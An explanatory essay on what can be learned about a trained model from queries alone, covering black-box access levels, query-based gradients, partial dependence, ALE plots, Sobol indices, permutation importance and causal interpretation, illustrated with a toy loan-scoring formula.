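# What can be understood about a trained model from its input-output map alone

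## What does it mean to know a model only through its inputs and outputs?

A trained model takes an input, such as a loan application, a photograph or a question typed in English, and returns an output, such as a score, a label or a passage of text. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Someone who wants to understand the finished model can study its weights, or can choose inputs and record the outputs. Many people can only do the second, because companies that sell access to their models over the internet often keep the weights private. How much they can learn this way is partly a mathematical question, but it also depends on what they want an explanation for.

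### The map and the mechanism

A model's input-output map is the function f that assigns an output to every possible input. Some models are partly random (a chatbot may answer the same question differently on two occasions), in which case f assigns each input a probability distribution over outputs. A query is one input submitted to the model together with the output it returns. Someone with black-box access can make queries but cannot see the model's weights or its activations, which are the intermediate values it computes while producing an output.

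Take a lender's scoring model with three yes/no inputs, where 1 means yes and 0 means no: steady income (x₁), a clean repayment record (x₂), and a flag for living in certain postcodes (x₃). The score is

f = 2·x₁ + 4·x₁·x₂

| | No clean record (x₂ = 0) | Clean record (x₂ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **No steady income (x₁ = 0)** | 0 | 0 |
| **Steady income (x₁ = 1)** | 2 | 6 |

The postcode flag, x₃, does not appear in the formula, so each cell holds for both of the flag's values. Eight queries are enough to establish the whole function. Because of the product x₁·x₂, a clean record adds 4 points for an applicant with a steady income and none for anyone else. Statisticians call this an interaction, the part of a function that no sum of single-input effects can reproduce.

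The table doesn't show how the lender's computer calculates these scores. One program might multiply and add. Another might store all eight answers and look them up. A third might add the postcode flag at the start and subtract it at the end, so it would read the postcode even though the postcode never changes the score. All three programs have the same input-output map but different mechanisms, where a mechanism is the internal steps by which a model computes its output.

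In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write a model as f_θ : X → Y, where X is the set of possible inputs, Y the set of outputs and θ the weights. Behavioural interpretability studies the model through pairs (x, f_θ(x)), with x taken from a finite test set D inside X. Mechanistic interpretability examines how the activations, and the weights that produce them, relate to the model's behaviour. The survey also asks mechanistic work to make causal claims, which means altering something inside the model and recording what changes. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, a behavioural description summarises the relation between input and output, while a mechanistic explanation tries to name the intermediate variables that produce it.

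Testing a model on the finite set D gives knowledge of f only on D, while the map covers all of X. A model with three yes/no inputs can be tested on all of X, but thirty such inputs already give more than a billion combinations. For large language models, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that sampling cannot efficiently cover the input space. D and X are easy to confuse. Barez and colleagues warn that two models with identical input-output behaviour may compute in radically different ways, one through robust features and the other through brittle shortcuts. This warning is correct and important for models that match on the tested inputs. But if they match on all of X, one cannot be more brittle than the other, because a shortcut that breaks must break on some input, and the two maps would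 differ there.

Further queries can, in principle, fill in the untested parts of the input-output map, but they can't show whether the lender's program multiplies or looks up its answers. How much this matters is a separate question.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls the dichotomy between behavioural and mechanistic approaches misleading at best. Researchers who study internals often infer what a component does by interfering with it and measuring the effect on behaviour, and patterns of failure in edge cases can indicate particular algorithms. If an adding machine goes wrong mostly on sums that involve a carry, digit-by-digit addition is a reasonable guess. This is a good point about how research proceeds, but the logical distinction still holds, because a lookup table containing the same errors would pass and fail exactly the same tests.

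### What a query returns

One trained model can have several input-output maps, depending on what its owner exposes. Seldon's *White-box and black-box models*, a documentation page for the explanation library Alibi, treats a black-box model as any function that takes an array of data and returns an array of predictions. For a classifier, the user decides whether that function returns the predicted class, the class probabilities or a raw decision score.

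A bare label is the least informative reply. *Label Forensics* (2025) works with a text classifier that returns only a class, with no measure of confidence. Suppose the lender approves everyone who scores 4 or more and reveals only the decision. The four cells of the table become no, no, no, yes. They no longer show the 2 points for a steady income, or whether one rejected applicant came closer to approval than another.

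A score restores those distances. If the model chooses among many classes, the winning class's score doesn't show how the remaining probability is spread over the others, so one needs the full probability vector. That vector still omits the logits, the unnormalised scores that a model converts into probabilities. *Adapting in the Dark* (2026) therefore counts probabilities as black-box output, but counts methods that need logits, such as temperature scaling, as grey-box. However, the vector determines the logits up to a single constant, which can be added to every logit without changing the probabilities. Temperature scaling can therefore be done from the probabilities alone, because dividing every logit by a number τ is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling so that they sum to one.

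Language models write text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. Often the user sees only the draws. According to Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, OpenAI's GPT models still return log-probabilities, Anthropic's Claude models never have, and Google's Gemini returned them at version 2.5 Pro but not at 3.1 Pro. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) describes the obvious way to estimate them when they are missing, which is to submit the same context m times and record the fraction of draws in which a given token comes next. This works for common tokens, but a token with probability 1 in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 draws. If it doesn't appear, its estimated probability is zero and the logarithm is minus infinity. Hsiao instead asks the model to state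 its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. That number can be useful for grading text, but the model generates it like any other output, and it need not equal any probability in f.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) gives widely used definitions of access to a model. Black-box users design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. Grey-box users also get a limited view of the inner workings, and white-box users get everything, including weights, activations and gradients. The paper classes sampling probabilities as grey-box, and Charnock and colleagues do the same with log-probabilities. This is sensible for security, because log-probabilities can leak details of a model's architecture, but it doesn't affect what the input-output map contains. If the map f assigns a distribution to every prompt, the probabilities are values of f, and hiding them makes f harder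 to measure without changing it.

Outside testers often observe the input-output map of a product, meaning a model together with the safety filters and instructions its developer has added. Charnock and colleagues point out that such guardrails can hide what the underlying model is able to do. A refusal is then a fact about the whole product, and the model alone might answer the same question.

### Gradients belong to the map

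Gradients look like a clear case of inside information, and the access schemes above list them under white-box. The gradient of f with respect to its inputs gives the rate at which the output changes as each input moves a little. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) calls two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs, however different their implementations, and notes that gradients do not depend on the implementation. They could hardly do so. The derivative with respect to input i is the limit, as h shrinks, of

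(f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x)) / h

where eᵢ is a step in input i alone. Everything in that expression is an output. Gradients with respect to the weights are a different thing and do belong to the mechanism. So do gradients with respect to a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers into which the model converts each token before it does anything else.

What access to the inside buys is speed. Software that can see the network obtains the whole gradient in one backward pass. By queries, the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) puts the cost at 120,001 calls for a single image, one for the image itself and one for each of its input values. Cai and Wunder (2023), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, use random nudges instead. They add noise to the whole input, query the result, and repeat. If the noise ε is Gaussian with variance σ² in each input, the estimate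 is

∇f(x) ≈ (1/n) · Σ f(x + εⱼ) · εⱼ / σ²

Noise that tends to produce high scores shifts the estimate toward itself, and the rest averages out. Strictly, this estimates the gradient of a smoothed version of f, and the estimate is noisy when there are few queries. The method also requires the model to return a score. If the model returns only a label, a tiny change to the input almost never changes the label, so the difference quotient is zero almost everywhere.

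### Why a summary needs an input distribution

The table of f is complete without any information about who applies for loans. But most questions people ask about a model, such as what score it gives on average or whether it turns down one group more often than another, also depend on the input distribution, the probabilities with which the inputs arise. If nine applicants in ten have both a steady income and a clean record and the tenth has neither, the average score is 5.4. If the proportions are reversed, the average is 0.6, even though f is the same.

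*P2NIA* (2025), a paper on auditing models for fairness, proves that if the auditor's distribution differs from the true one by α in total variation, the auditor's fairness figure can be wrong by as much as α. Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. The proof uses an input b that never equals 1 in the true population but equals 1 with probability α in the auditor's sample. If a model treats two groups alike when b = 0 and decides purely by group when b = 1, the true gap between the groups is zero, but the auditor measures a gap of α.

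Averaging a model's scores with one input held fixed also requires deciding what to do with the other inputs. Suppose that, among the lender's applicants, income and record are independent coin flips, and applicants live in a flagged postcode exactly when their record is clean. To calculate the average score for a flagged postcode, we must choose which incomes and records to average over.

One way to answer is to average over only the applicants who live there. They all have clean records and half of them have a steady income, so the average is (0 + 6)/2 = 3. For the other postcodes it is (0 + 2)/2 = 1. This is the conditional average, which fixes some inputs and draws the rest from the cases that share the fixed values. The other way is to set the flag to 1 and draw income and record from the whole population. That gives (0 + 0 + 2 + 6)/4 = 2, and setting the flag to 0 gives 2 again. This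 is the marginal average. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) writes the conditional average as E[F(X) | X_S = x_S] and the marginal average as E[F(x_S, X_−S)], where S is the set of fixed inputs. The two are equal when the inputs are independent.

The conditional average shows a 2-point advantage for the flagged postcodes even though the model doesn't use postcodes. This result is correct, because the conditional average describes the applicants and the model together. The marginal average isolates the model, but computing it requires querying the model on applicants who do not exist, such as a person in a flagged postcode with a blemished record. Such a combination is an off-support input, meaning that it never occurs under the input distribution, though anyone can still submit it. *Rethinking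 XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that marginal averaging frequently produces these combinations, and that they may lead to misleading explanations when inputs are highly correlated.

A second model, g = 2·x₁ + 4·x₁·x₃, uses the postcode where f uses the repayment record. On every real applicant x₂ equals x₃, so f and g give the same score. Their conditional averages by postcode are also the same, at 3 and 1, but their marginal averages are 2 and 2 for f and 3 and 1 for g. A single off-support query can distinguish the models. For an applicant with a steady income, a clean record and an unflagged postcode, f returns 6 and g returns 2.

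*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for attributions, the numbers that express each input's share in one output. Its models classify network traffic, and valid traffic records obey certain rules. For example, a maximum is at least as large as the mean, and flags specific to the TCP protocol are zero for other traffic. If two models give the same outputs on all valid records, any attribution procedure that queries only valid records returns the same result for both. If the procedure also queries invalid records, a single output on one of them can change the result.

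Whether the difference between f and g matters depends on why the inputs that separate them have never occurred. A record of non-TCP traffic with TCP flags set is nonsense, and a model's output on it may be little more than an accident of training. But a person with a clean record could move to the wrong postcode, so a difference between f and g on that input matters.

### What would count as interpretation

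People who say they have interpreted the lender's model could mean several things. The most modest is that they can predict its output for a new applicant. Queries alone can get close to this. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model queried 32 clinical prediction models, from logistic regressions to neural networks, and wrote a surrogate for each, meaning a simpler model that imitates another's outputs. The surrogates reproduced the log-odds on test inputs with a mean R² of 0.976, where 1 is a perfect match, and a typical run took 16 minutes. But a surrogate can match a model on the cases that occur and still depend on the wrong input. For example, g would score a perfect 1 as a surrogate for f on the lender's real applicants, even though f uses a different input.

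Interpretation might also mean a summary, such as "the postcode makes no difference, and a clean record counts only alongside a steady income", or an explanation of one output, such as why this applicant got 6. Income alone adds 2 points. The other 4 require both income and record, and f does not determine how to divide them between the two.

The most demanding sense is being able to reason about f without running it. For example, we can tell from the formula that losing a steady income never raises anyone's score, because both terms contain x₁ and neither is ever negative. With three inputs, we can see this just as quickly from the table. With thirty, nobody can read the table, and people disagree about whether a short formula then helps a person reason in a way that the map itself does not.

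## What do averages over the inputs show, and when do they mislead?

When the table of f is too large to read, people usually start by varying one input and averaging over the others. The lender's score is small enough that we can check every such average by hand. Suppose first that its three inputs are independent fair coin flips, so that marginal and conditional averages agree.

### Partial dependence

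Jerome Friedman introduced partial dependence in 2001, and it became the most popular way to picture the effect of one input on a black-box model. Split the inputs into a set S that we care about and the remaining set C. The partial dependence of f on S is

PD(x_S) = E[f(x_S, X_C)] = ∫ f(x_S, x_C) dP(x_C)

which is the marginal average, plotted as x_S varies. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, give the usual estimate from n rows of data:

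(1/n) · Σᵢ f(x_S, x_iC)

In practice this means picking a value, writing it into the chosen column of every row, querying the model on all the altered rows, averaging the outputs, and then repeating this for each remaining value. A curve with 20 points from 1,000 rows takes 20,000 queries.

For the lender's score, partial dependence rises from 0 to 4 with a steady income and from 1 to 3 with a clean record. It stays at 2 for both values of the postcode flag. These averages are correct, but no applicant gains 2 points from a clean record. Half gain 4 and the other half gain nothing.

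Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which Goldstein and colleagues proposed in 2015, plot the model's output separately for each row. The curve for row i is f(x_S, x_iC), where x_S varies and x_iC is that row's own values for the other inputs. The partial dependence curve is the mean of all the ICE curves. For the repayment record, some ICE curves rise from 2 to 6 and the others stay flat at 0, which makes the interaction visible.

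Friedman's choice of average is well justified. If f is a sum h_S(x_S) + h_C(x_C), partial dependence returns h_S up to an added constant, and if f is a product h_S(x_S) · h_C(x_C), it returns h_S up to a multiplier. Zhao and Hastie point out that conditional averages have neither property. But the multiplier is the mean of h_C, and when that mean is zero, partial dependence is zero everywhere, even if f depends on x_S.

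Averaging can hide a variable's effect when that effect runs in opposite directions for different rows. Let x₁ and x₂ each be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let f = x₁·x₂. *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables"* (Zhao, 2024) uses this example for a related purpose. The ICE curves for x₁ rise from −1 to +1 in half the rows and fall from +1 to −1 in the other half, so their average is flat at zero. A lender's model could behave like this if a longer loan raised the score of salaried applicants and lowered the score of self-employed applicants by the same amount. Anyone who looked only at the average curve would think the length of the loan made no difference.

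So a model can use an input even if that input's partial dependence curve is flat. But if the curve isn't flat and the averages are exact, the output must depend on that input somewhere. Whether the curve is flat also depends on the population. If three quarters of rows have x₂ = +1, the partial dependence on x₁ becomes x₁/2, a rising line, even though f hasn't changed.

### Splitting a function into effects

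ICE curves reveal that effects differ between rows, but with thirty inputs it can be hard to see which other input is responsible. The functional ANOVA decomposition gives interactions their own terms:

f(x) = f₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ_{i<j} fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f₁…ₙ(x₁, …, xₙ)

Bastian and Rabitz (2018), in *High Dimensional Model Representation as a Glass Box in Supervised Machine Learning*, give a recursive recipe for independent inputs. Start with the mean output, then at each stage take the partial dependence on a set of inputs and subtract everything that smaller sets have already explained:

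- f₀ = E[f(X)]
- fᵢ(xᵢ) = PD(xᵢ) − f₀
- fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = PD(xᵢ, xⱼ) − fᵢ(xᵢ) − fⱼ(xⱼ) − f₀

The lender's mean score is (0 + 0 + 2 + 6)/4 = 2. Partial dependence is 0 or 4 on income and 1 or 3 on the record. Subtracting the mean gives a main effect of −2 or +2 for income and −1 or +1 for the record. The interaction is what remains of each score after subtracting the mean and both main effects.

| Steady income | Clean record | Score | Mean | Income effect | Record effect | Interaction |
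|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 2 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 2 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| Yes | No | 2 | 2 | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Yes | Yes | 6 | 2 | +2 | +1 | +1 |

Each effect averages to zero over any one of its inputs, so the variances of the effects add up to the variance of the score. The covariance of two different effects is the mean of their product. At least one input belongs to only one of the two, and averaging over that input first gives zero, so the covariance is zero. The variance of the score is (4 + 4 + 0 + 16)/4 = 6, made up of 4 for income, 1 for the record and 1 for the interaction.

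Dividing by the total gives the Sobol indices, after the mathematician I. M. Sobol:

S_u = Var(f_u) / Var(f)

Here the indices are 2/3 for income, 1/6 for the record and 1/6 for their interaction. An input's total index adds up every term that contains the input, so it is 5/6 for income and 1/3 for the record. The total indices sum to more than 1 because both include the interaction. For the product of random signs, both main-effect indices are 0 and both total indices are 1, so the total indices show the dependence that doesn't appear in the flat curves.

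The Sobol indices do not describe the lender's formula. Its largest term is the product 4·x₁·x₂, but the interaction accounts for only a sixth of the variance, because most of the product appears as main effects. Hu, Nair and colleagues (2023) make the same point in *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* with f = |x₁|·x₂. The decomposition represents this product as a sum of main effects and an interaction, and need not recover the original expression.

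The split also depends heavily on the input distribution. Bastian and Rabitz work out the case where f is the product of n independent inputs with the same mean and standard deviation. If ρ is the standard deviation divided by the mean, each main effect has variance proportional to ρ², while the whole function has variance proportional to (1 + ρ²)ⁿ − 1. The main effects together therefore explain a share

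n·ρ² / ((1 + ρ²)ⁿ − 1)

For ten inputs, this is about 96% when ρ = 0.1 and about 1% when ρ = 1. Ten single-input curves are therefore an excellent summary of the function at ρ = 0.1 and a nearly worthless summary of the same function at ρ = 1.

With n inputs the decomposition has 2ⁿ terms, too many to inspect when n is large. Bastian and Rabitz say that terms with at most three inputs suffice in most applications. That is plausible for physical systems with sensibly chosen variables, but it's an empirical claim, so users should check how much variance the omitted terms account for. Hu and colleagues avoid the question by training models that contain only main effects and pairwise interactions, so every term fits on a one- or two-dimensional plot.

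Partial dependence can also serve as an instruction to a model. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, start from cases where an expert knows the shape of the average response to some inputs. They train a neural network to minimise

(1 − λ) · (squared prediction error) + λ · (squared gap between the network's partial dependence and the known shape)

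where λ sets the weight of the expert's knowledge. If the expert knows the shape but not its constants, training alternates between the network and the constants.

In one test, researchers constrained networks' joint partial dependence on two inputs, x₀ and x₁. They used a standard artificial problem in which the outcome is 10·sin(π·x₀·x₁) + 20·(x₂ − 0.5)² + 10·x₃ + 5·x₄ plus noise, and five further inputs have no effect. With 300, 150 or 50 training examples, the constrained networks predicted better than unconstrained ones and came closer to the true partial dependence. With 50 examples, enforcing an approximate shape on an evenly spaced grid worked better than enforcing the exact function only at the observed points, because the grid covered regions with little data.

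This is a useful way to add knowledge, but it only weakly constrains any single prediction. In the decomposition, it fixes the mean and the effects that involve only the chosen inputs, and leaves every interaction with the other inputs free. For example, if two inputs are independent random signs, a network could add any multiple of their product to its output and still satisfy the same constraint on either sign, and only the prediction error would penalize the added term.

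### Correlated inputs

Real inputs are rarely independent. When the lender's postcodes matched repayment records exactly, the conditional average attributed an effect to a flag that the model ignores. The marginal average avoided this only by querying the model on input combinations that don't occur in the data. Such queries can be a severe problem for partial dependence. Apley (2016) warns in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* that the curves require predictions far outside the region the training data covers, where the model's outputs can be unreliable.

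Apley's alternative, later published with Zhu, is the accumulated local effects (ALE) plot. Instead of averaging outputs, it averages small changes in output, and only over rows that are already near the value in question:

ALE(x₁) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x₁ | X₁ = t] dt

with the integral running from the bottom of the input's range up to x₁.

*BRP-GABLE* (2026), a rule-based prediction framework, uses the standard estimation procedure on a model of survival times. It divides each continuous input into 20 intervals at quantiles of the data. For each row in an interval, it queries the model twice, with that input set to the interval's upper and lower boundaries and all other inputs at their observed values. The mean difference between the two predictions is the interval's local effect. It adds the local effects from left to right to get the curve, then shifts the curve to centre it on zero. Each row needs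 only two queries, so 1,000 rows take 2,000 queries regardless of the number of intervals.

The methods give different results for f = x₁·x₂ when x₁ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and x₂ almost equals x₁ in every row.

| Method | What it averages | Curve for x₁, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| ICE | Nothing; each row has its own curve | x₂·x₁, a straight line with slope x₂ |
| Partial dependence | Outputs, over the other inputs of all rows | x₁/2 |
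| Conditional average | Outputs, over rows that have this value of x₁ | x₁² |
| ALE | Local changes in output, over rows near each value of x₁, then summed | x₁²/2 |

The conditional average rises by 1 over the range, because x₂ rises with x₁ and the average includes both contributions. ALE removes the contribution of x₂ and rises by 1/2. Partial dependence also rises by 1/2, but computing it requires evaluating the model at combinations such as x₁ = 1 with x₂ = 0, which never occur.

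ALE is usually the better choice for continuous inputs that move together. In the example, however, the ALE curve bends although every ICE curve is straight. Its slope on the left comes from rows with a small x₂ and its slope on the right from rows with a large x₂, so no single row follows the curve. An ALE plot therefore doesn't reliably show what would happen to one applicant whose income rose from the lowest to the highest value.

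ALE also makes off-support queries when an input has only two values, because the smallest possible step is then the whole range. Zhao gives the version for this case, which averages f(1, x₂) − f(0, x₂) over the rows where the first input is 0. For the postcode flag, this average is 0 for the lender's model f and 2 for the model g that uses postcode instead of repayment record. Both values are correct, but f and g agree on all real applicants, so ALE needed off-support queries to distinguish them.

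Correlation between inputs also complicates the functional ANOVA decomposition. The variance of f then includes covariances between effects, so Bastian and Rabitz report two numbers for each term, one for its own variance and one for its covariance with the others. Hu and colleagues give the example f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁·x₂. If x₁ and x₂ are highly correlated, x₁·x₂ closely resembles x₁², and a procedure that fits main effects first will absorb part of the interaction into curved main effects. When one input is an exact copy of another, as with the record and the postcode, the data can't show how much of an effect belongs to each.

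### Permutation importance

Leo Breiman's permutation importance, from 2001, is one of the oldest ways to measure how much each input matters with a single number. The method shuffles one column of the data so that each row receives some other row's value, queries the model on the shuffled rows, and records how much the prediction error rises.

With independent inputs, permutation importance is closely related to the Sobol indices. Suppose the lender's score predicts its target perfectly and error is measured as the squared difference. Shuffling income changes its value in half the rows, and each change moves the score by 2 or by 6, so the mean squared error rises by (4 + 36)/4 = 10. That is twice the part of the score's variance that involves income, which is 5. Shuffling the record raises the error by 4, again twice the variance that involves it, which is 2. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues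 (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, prove the general relation for perfect predictors under squared error.

However, shuffling an input breaks its links to the other inputs. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

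To measure the damage, the researchers generated data with a known right answer. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1, plus a little noise. Inputs x₁ to x₅ had weight 1, x₆ had weight 0, and x₇ to x₁₀ had weights 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. All were independent except x₁ and x₂, whose correlation the researchers could set. They trained linear models, random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks with 20 hidden units on samples of 2,000 rows, then ranked the inputs by permutation importance and averaged the ranks over repeated simulations.

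When x₁ and x₂ were uncorrelated, all three kinds of model ranked the inputs correctly. At a correlation of 0.9 the linear models still did, but the random forests and neural networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, which have the same weight, and often above x₉, whose weight is 20% larger. A second experiment lowered the weights of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8 and varied the sample size from 100 to 5,000. With small samples, even modest correlation made x₁ and x₂ look more important than x₃ to x₅. Larger samples removed this error when the correlation was weak and reduced it when the correlation was strong.

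A simpler experiment shows where the error comes from. The outcome was x₁ plus a little noise, so x₂ had no effect, but the two inputs had a correlation of 0.9. The 200 data points lay along the diagonal of a square, while shuffled points fill the whole square, including the corner where x₁ is large and x₂ is small. A decision tree cuts the square into rectangles and predicts the average outcome in each, so a rectangle that covers the empty corner must extend to where there are data. In some trees it extends to points where both inputs are large, and the prediction is correctly high, while in others it extends to points where both are small, and the prediction is low. The forest averages these predictions, so its output in the corner depends on x₂. Neural networks had a different problem. Hooker and colleagues trained 100 of them and found that their outputs varied much more between networks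 in the empty corners.

Hooker and colleagues treat the importance score as an estimate of how much x₂ matters in the relationship that generated the data, and as that estimate it is clearly wrong. But they separate this use from auditing a fixed model. The trained forest does give different outputs in the corner when x₂ changes, so the score accurately summarizes the forest's input-output map on the shuffled inputs. An auditor should know, though, that much of the score comes from inputs that the forest will never receive in use. Linear models pass the test because, when the true relationship is also linear, a straight line fitted on the diagonal remains nearly correct in the corners.

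### Remedies for extrapolation

Hooker and colleagues consider four replacements:

- Draw new values of the input from its distribution given the other inputs, and keep the trained model.
- Drop the input and train a new model.
- Shuffle the input and train a new model.
- Draw new values given the other inputs and train a new model.

Under squared error, all four estimate the same quantity, up to a factor of two. In simulations, they ranked the inputs in the same order and didn't overstate the importance of x₁ and x₂. Each requires at least one more model, either of the outcome or of how the inputs depend on each other.

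The choice can change which inputs appear important in real data. In records of hourly bicycle rentals with 14 inputs, temperature appeared important by a random forest's built-in permutation measure, but quite unimportant when the researchers shuffled each column and retrained the model. They warn that someone choosing inputs by the built-in measure might have kept temperature and discarded the year.

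Retraining after a shuffle isn't fully reliable either. In another simulation, Hooker and colleagues added noise inputs that were correlated with the real ones but carried no further information about the outcome. A test at the 5% level should flag such inputs about 5% of the time, but with shuffled replacements it flagged them far more often in many settings. Drawing the replacements from the correct conditional distribution brought the rate back to about 5%, which is why they prefer to retrain with replacements drawn this way.

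For someone with only black-box access, though, retraining is a poor substitute. It needs the training data and the true outcomes. It also replaces the lender's finished model, which only the conditional draw leaves unchanged, so it measures what a learning method can do without an input rather than what the lender's model does with it.

Conditional importance can also mislead, because it captures only information that no other input supplies. In the lender's data, the postcode determines the repayment record, so a conditional draw never changes the record and its importance is 0. Retraining without the record doesn't increase the error either, because the new model can use the postcode. Yet the lender's model f uses the record, which accounts for 4 of the 6 points for the best applicants. Removing both the record and the postcode and then retraining raises the mean squared error by 2, and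 Hooker and colleagues recommend this kind of joint removal as the most reliable check. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) reports that marginal and conditional importance often differ drastically when inputs are highly correlated and that each has serious shortcomings.

Borgonovo and colleagues draw new values of an input conditional on the others, without retraining the model. They convert each input to a normal scale according to its rank, predict it from the other inputs, shuffle the prediction errors, add them back to the predictions and convert the result to the original scale. If the inputs' ranks depend on each other as those of correlated normal variables do (a Gaussian copula), the new rows follow the original distribution exactly. Rerunning Hooker's ten-input test, they computed that the correct conditional importance of x₁ falls from 0.167 to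 0.033 as its correlation with x₂ rises from 0 to 0.9. Estimates from ordinary shuffling stayed near 0.167 for linear models and neural networks and went above it for random forests. Those from the new method came close to 0.033 for the first two and varied more for forests.

Their results were more striking on the Boston housing data, which covers 506 areas and gives house prices in thousands of dollars. The model that predicted best was a linear regression with pairwise interaction terms. Shuffling the residential zoning column raised its mean squared error by about 220, when the variance of the prices is only 84. The restricted shuffle raised it by 0.72. For the crime rate, the increase was about 95 with the ordinary shuffle and 0.65 with the restricted one. Products of inputs can become huge when a shuffle pairs values that never occur together, so a model that predicts well on real rows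 can still make large errors on shuffled ones. The random forest was much less affected because it averages observed prices and can't go beyond their range.

However, a second restricted method from the same paper still gave zoning an importance of 54, compared with 0.72 from the first. This method generates artificial copies of the inputs, called knockoffs, after the same conversion to a normal scale. Such a large disagreement is a reason to compare the distribution of predictions before and after a shuffle, as the researchers also do. Predictions far outside the usual range are a sign that the importance score comes from extrapolation.

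### From the model to the world

People often read a partial dependence curve as a prediction about the world. If the curve for air pollution slopes down, they conclude that cleaner air would raise house prices. Zhao distinguishes this from explaining the model. A person who queries a model sets its inputs directly, so no hidden factor can influence both the chosen input and the output, whereas in the world a hidden factor can influence both pollution and house prices.

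There is nevertheless a close connection, which Zhao and Hastie call a curious coincidence. Judea Pearl's back-door adjustment formula gives the expected outcome Y if someone intervened to set X_S to x_S, written do(X_S = x_S):

E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = ∫ E[Y | X_S = x_S, X_C = x_C] dP(x_C)

If the model has learned the expected outcome for each input, then f(x_S, x_C) equals the expectation inside the integral, and the right-hand side is the partial dependence of f. The curve then has a causal meaning if X_C meets two conditions in a causal diagram.

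The inputs in C must not be effects of X_S. Suppose the lender's score is also the expected repayment in thousands of dollars. Suppose too that half of all applicants have a steady income, and that a steady income raises the chance of a clean record from 1/4 to 3/4. Half of all applicants then have a clean record, and partial dependence on income still rises from 0 to 4. But giving everyone a steady income would also improve their records, so the expected repayment would be 2 + 4 · 3/4 = 5. Partial dependence leaves out the part of the effect that passes through the record. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that, for a model's output, partial dependence shows the natural direct effect, which is the effect when all other inputs keep the values they had before the intervention. The paper proposes a separate plot for the total effect, and that plot requires a causal model of the inputs.

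The inputs in C must also block every back-door path, which is a chain of links connecting X_S to Y that starts with an arrow into X_S. Such a path usually arises from a common cause. If wealthy parents make both a steady income and repayment more likely, and the data don't record parental wealth, the curve will mix the effect of parental wealth with that of income. Including more inputs doesn't always help. Zhao and Hastie give a diagram in which adjusting for a common effect of two other inputs opens a path that had been closed.

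Zhao and Hastie plot partial dependence curves for the Boston housing data, with nitric oxides as the input and house price as the outcome. The curves from three tree-based models suggest that prices hardly respond to pollution until it reaches about 0.67 in the dataset's units, where they drop. To read the curves causally, Zhao and Hastie assume that pollution doesn't cause any of the other inputs, such as crime or distance to the city centre, and that those inputs block all back-door paths. They call these assumptions subjective judgments and leave open whether the drop is causal. The second assumption seems weaker, since thirteen columns of data are unlikely to contain everything that affects both pollution and prices.

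An accurate model can also support the wrong decision when practice changes. Zhao and Hastie describe a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care. A curve showing that asthma lowers predicted risk would describe the model correctly, but sending patients with asthma home because of it would be dangerous.

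Better querying can't establish the conditions needed to read the curve causally. Suppose a teacher trains a model to estimate students' study hours from their grades. The average prediction rises with the grade, but if studying causes grades, giving a student extra points won't change the hours already spent. Suppose another school assigns more study time to students with higher grades and produces exactly the same data. Training would give the same model and the same curve, but extra points would lead to more studying at that school. *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) states the general result that observational data alone can neither verify nor refute the back-door criterion. To tell the two cases apart, the teacher has to know which school the data came from, or change some grades and see whether study time changes.

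## What can be learned from the distribution of a model's outputs?

Partial dependence fixes one or two inputs and averages over the rest. An auditor can also sample all the inputs together from the input distribution and record the model's outputs. These outputs are a sample from the output distribution, the distribution of f(X). If the lender's three inputs are independent coin flips, the score is 0 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4 and 6 with probability 1/4.

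The output distribution doesn't show who gets which score, because the model g, which uses the postcode in place of the repayment record, has exactly the same distribution. But the distribution is enough to answer many practical questions, such as how often a chatbot refuses a request, and we can estimate it without a theory of how the model works.

### What sampling estimates well

The mean of n sampled outputs has a standard error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the output. The lender's score has variance 6, so the standard error is about 0.24 with 100 random applicants and about 0.024 with 10,000. Ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many queries. The formula doesn't include the number of inputs, so sampling is as accurate for a model with a million inputs as for one with three, if their outputs have the same standard deviation. Sampling therefore works on models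 whose full input-output tables are too large to fill in.

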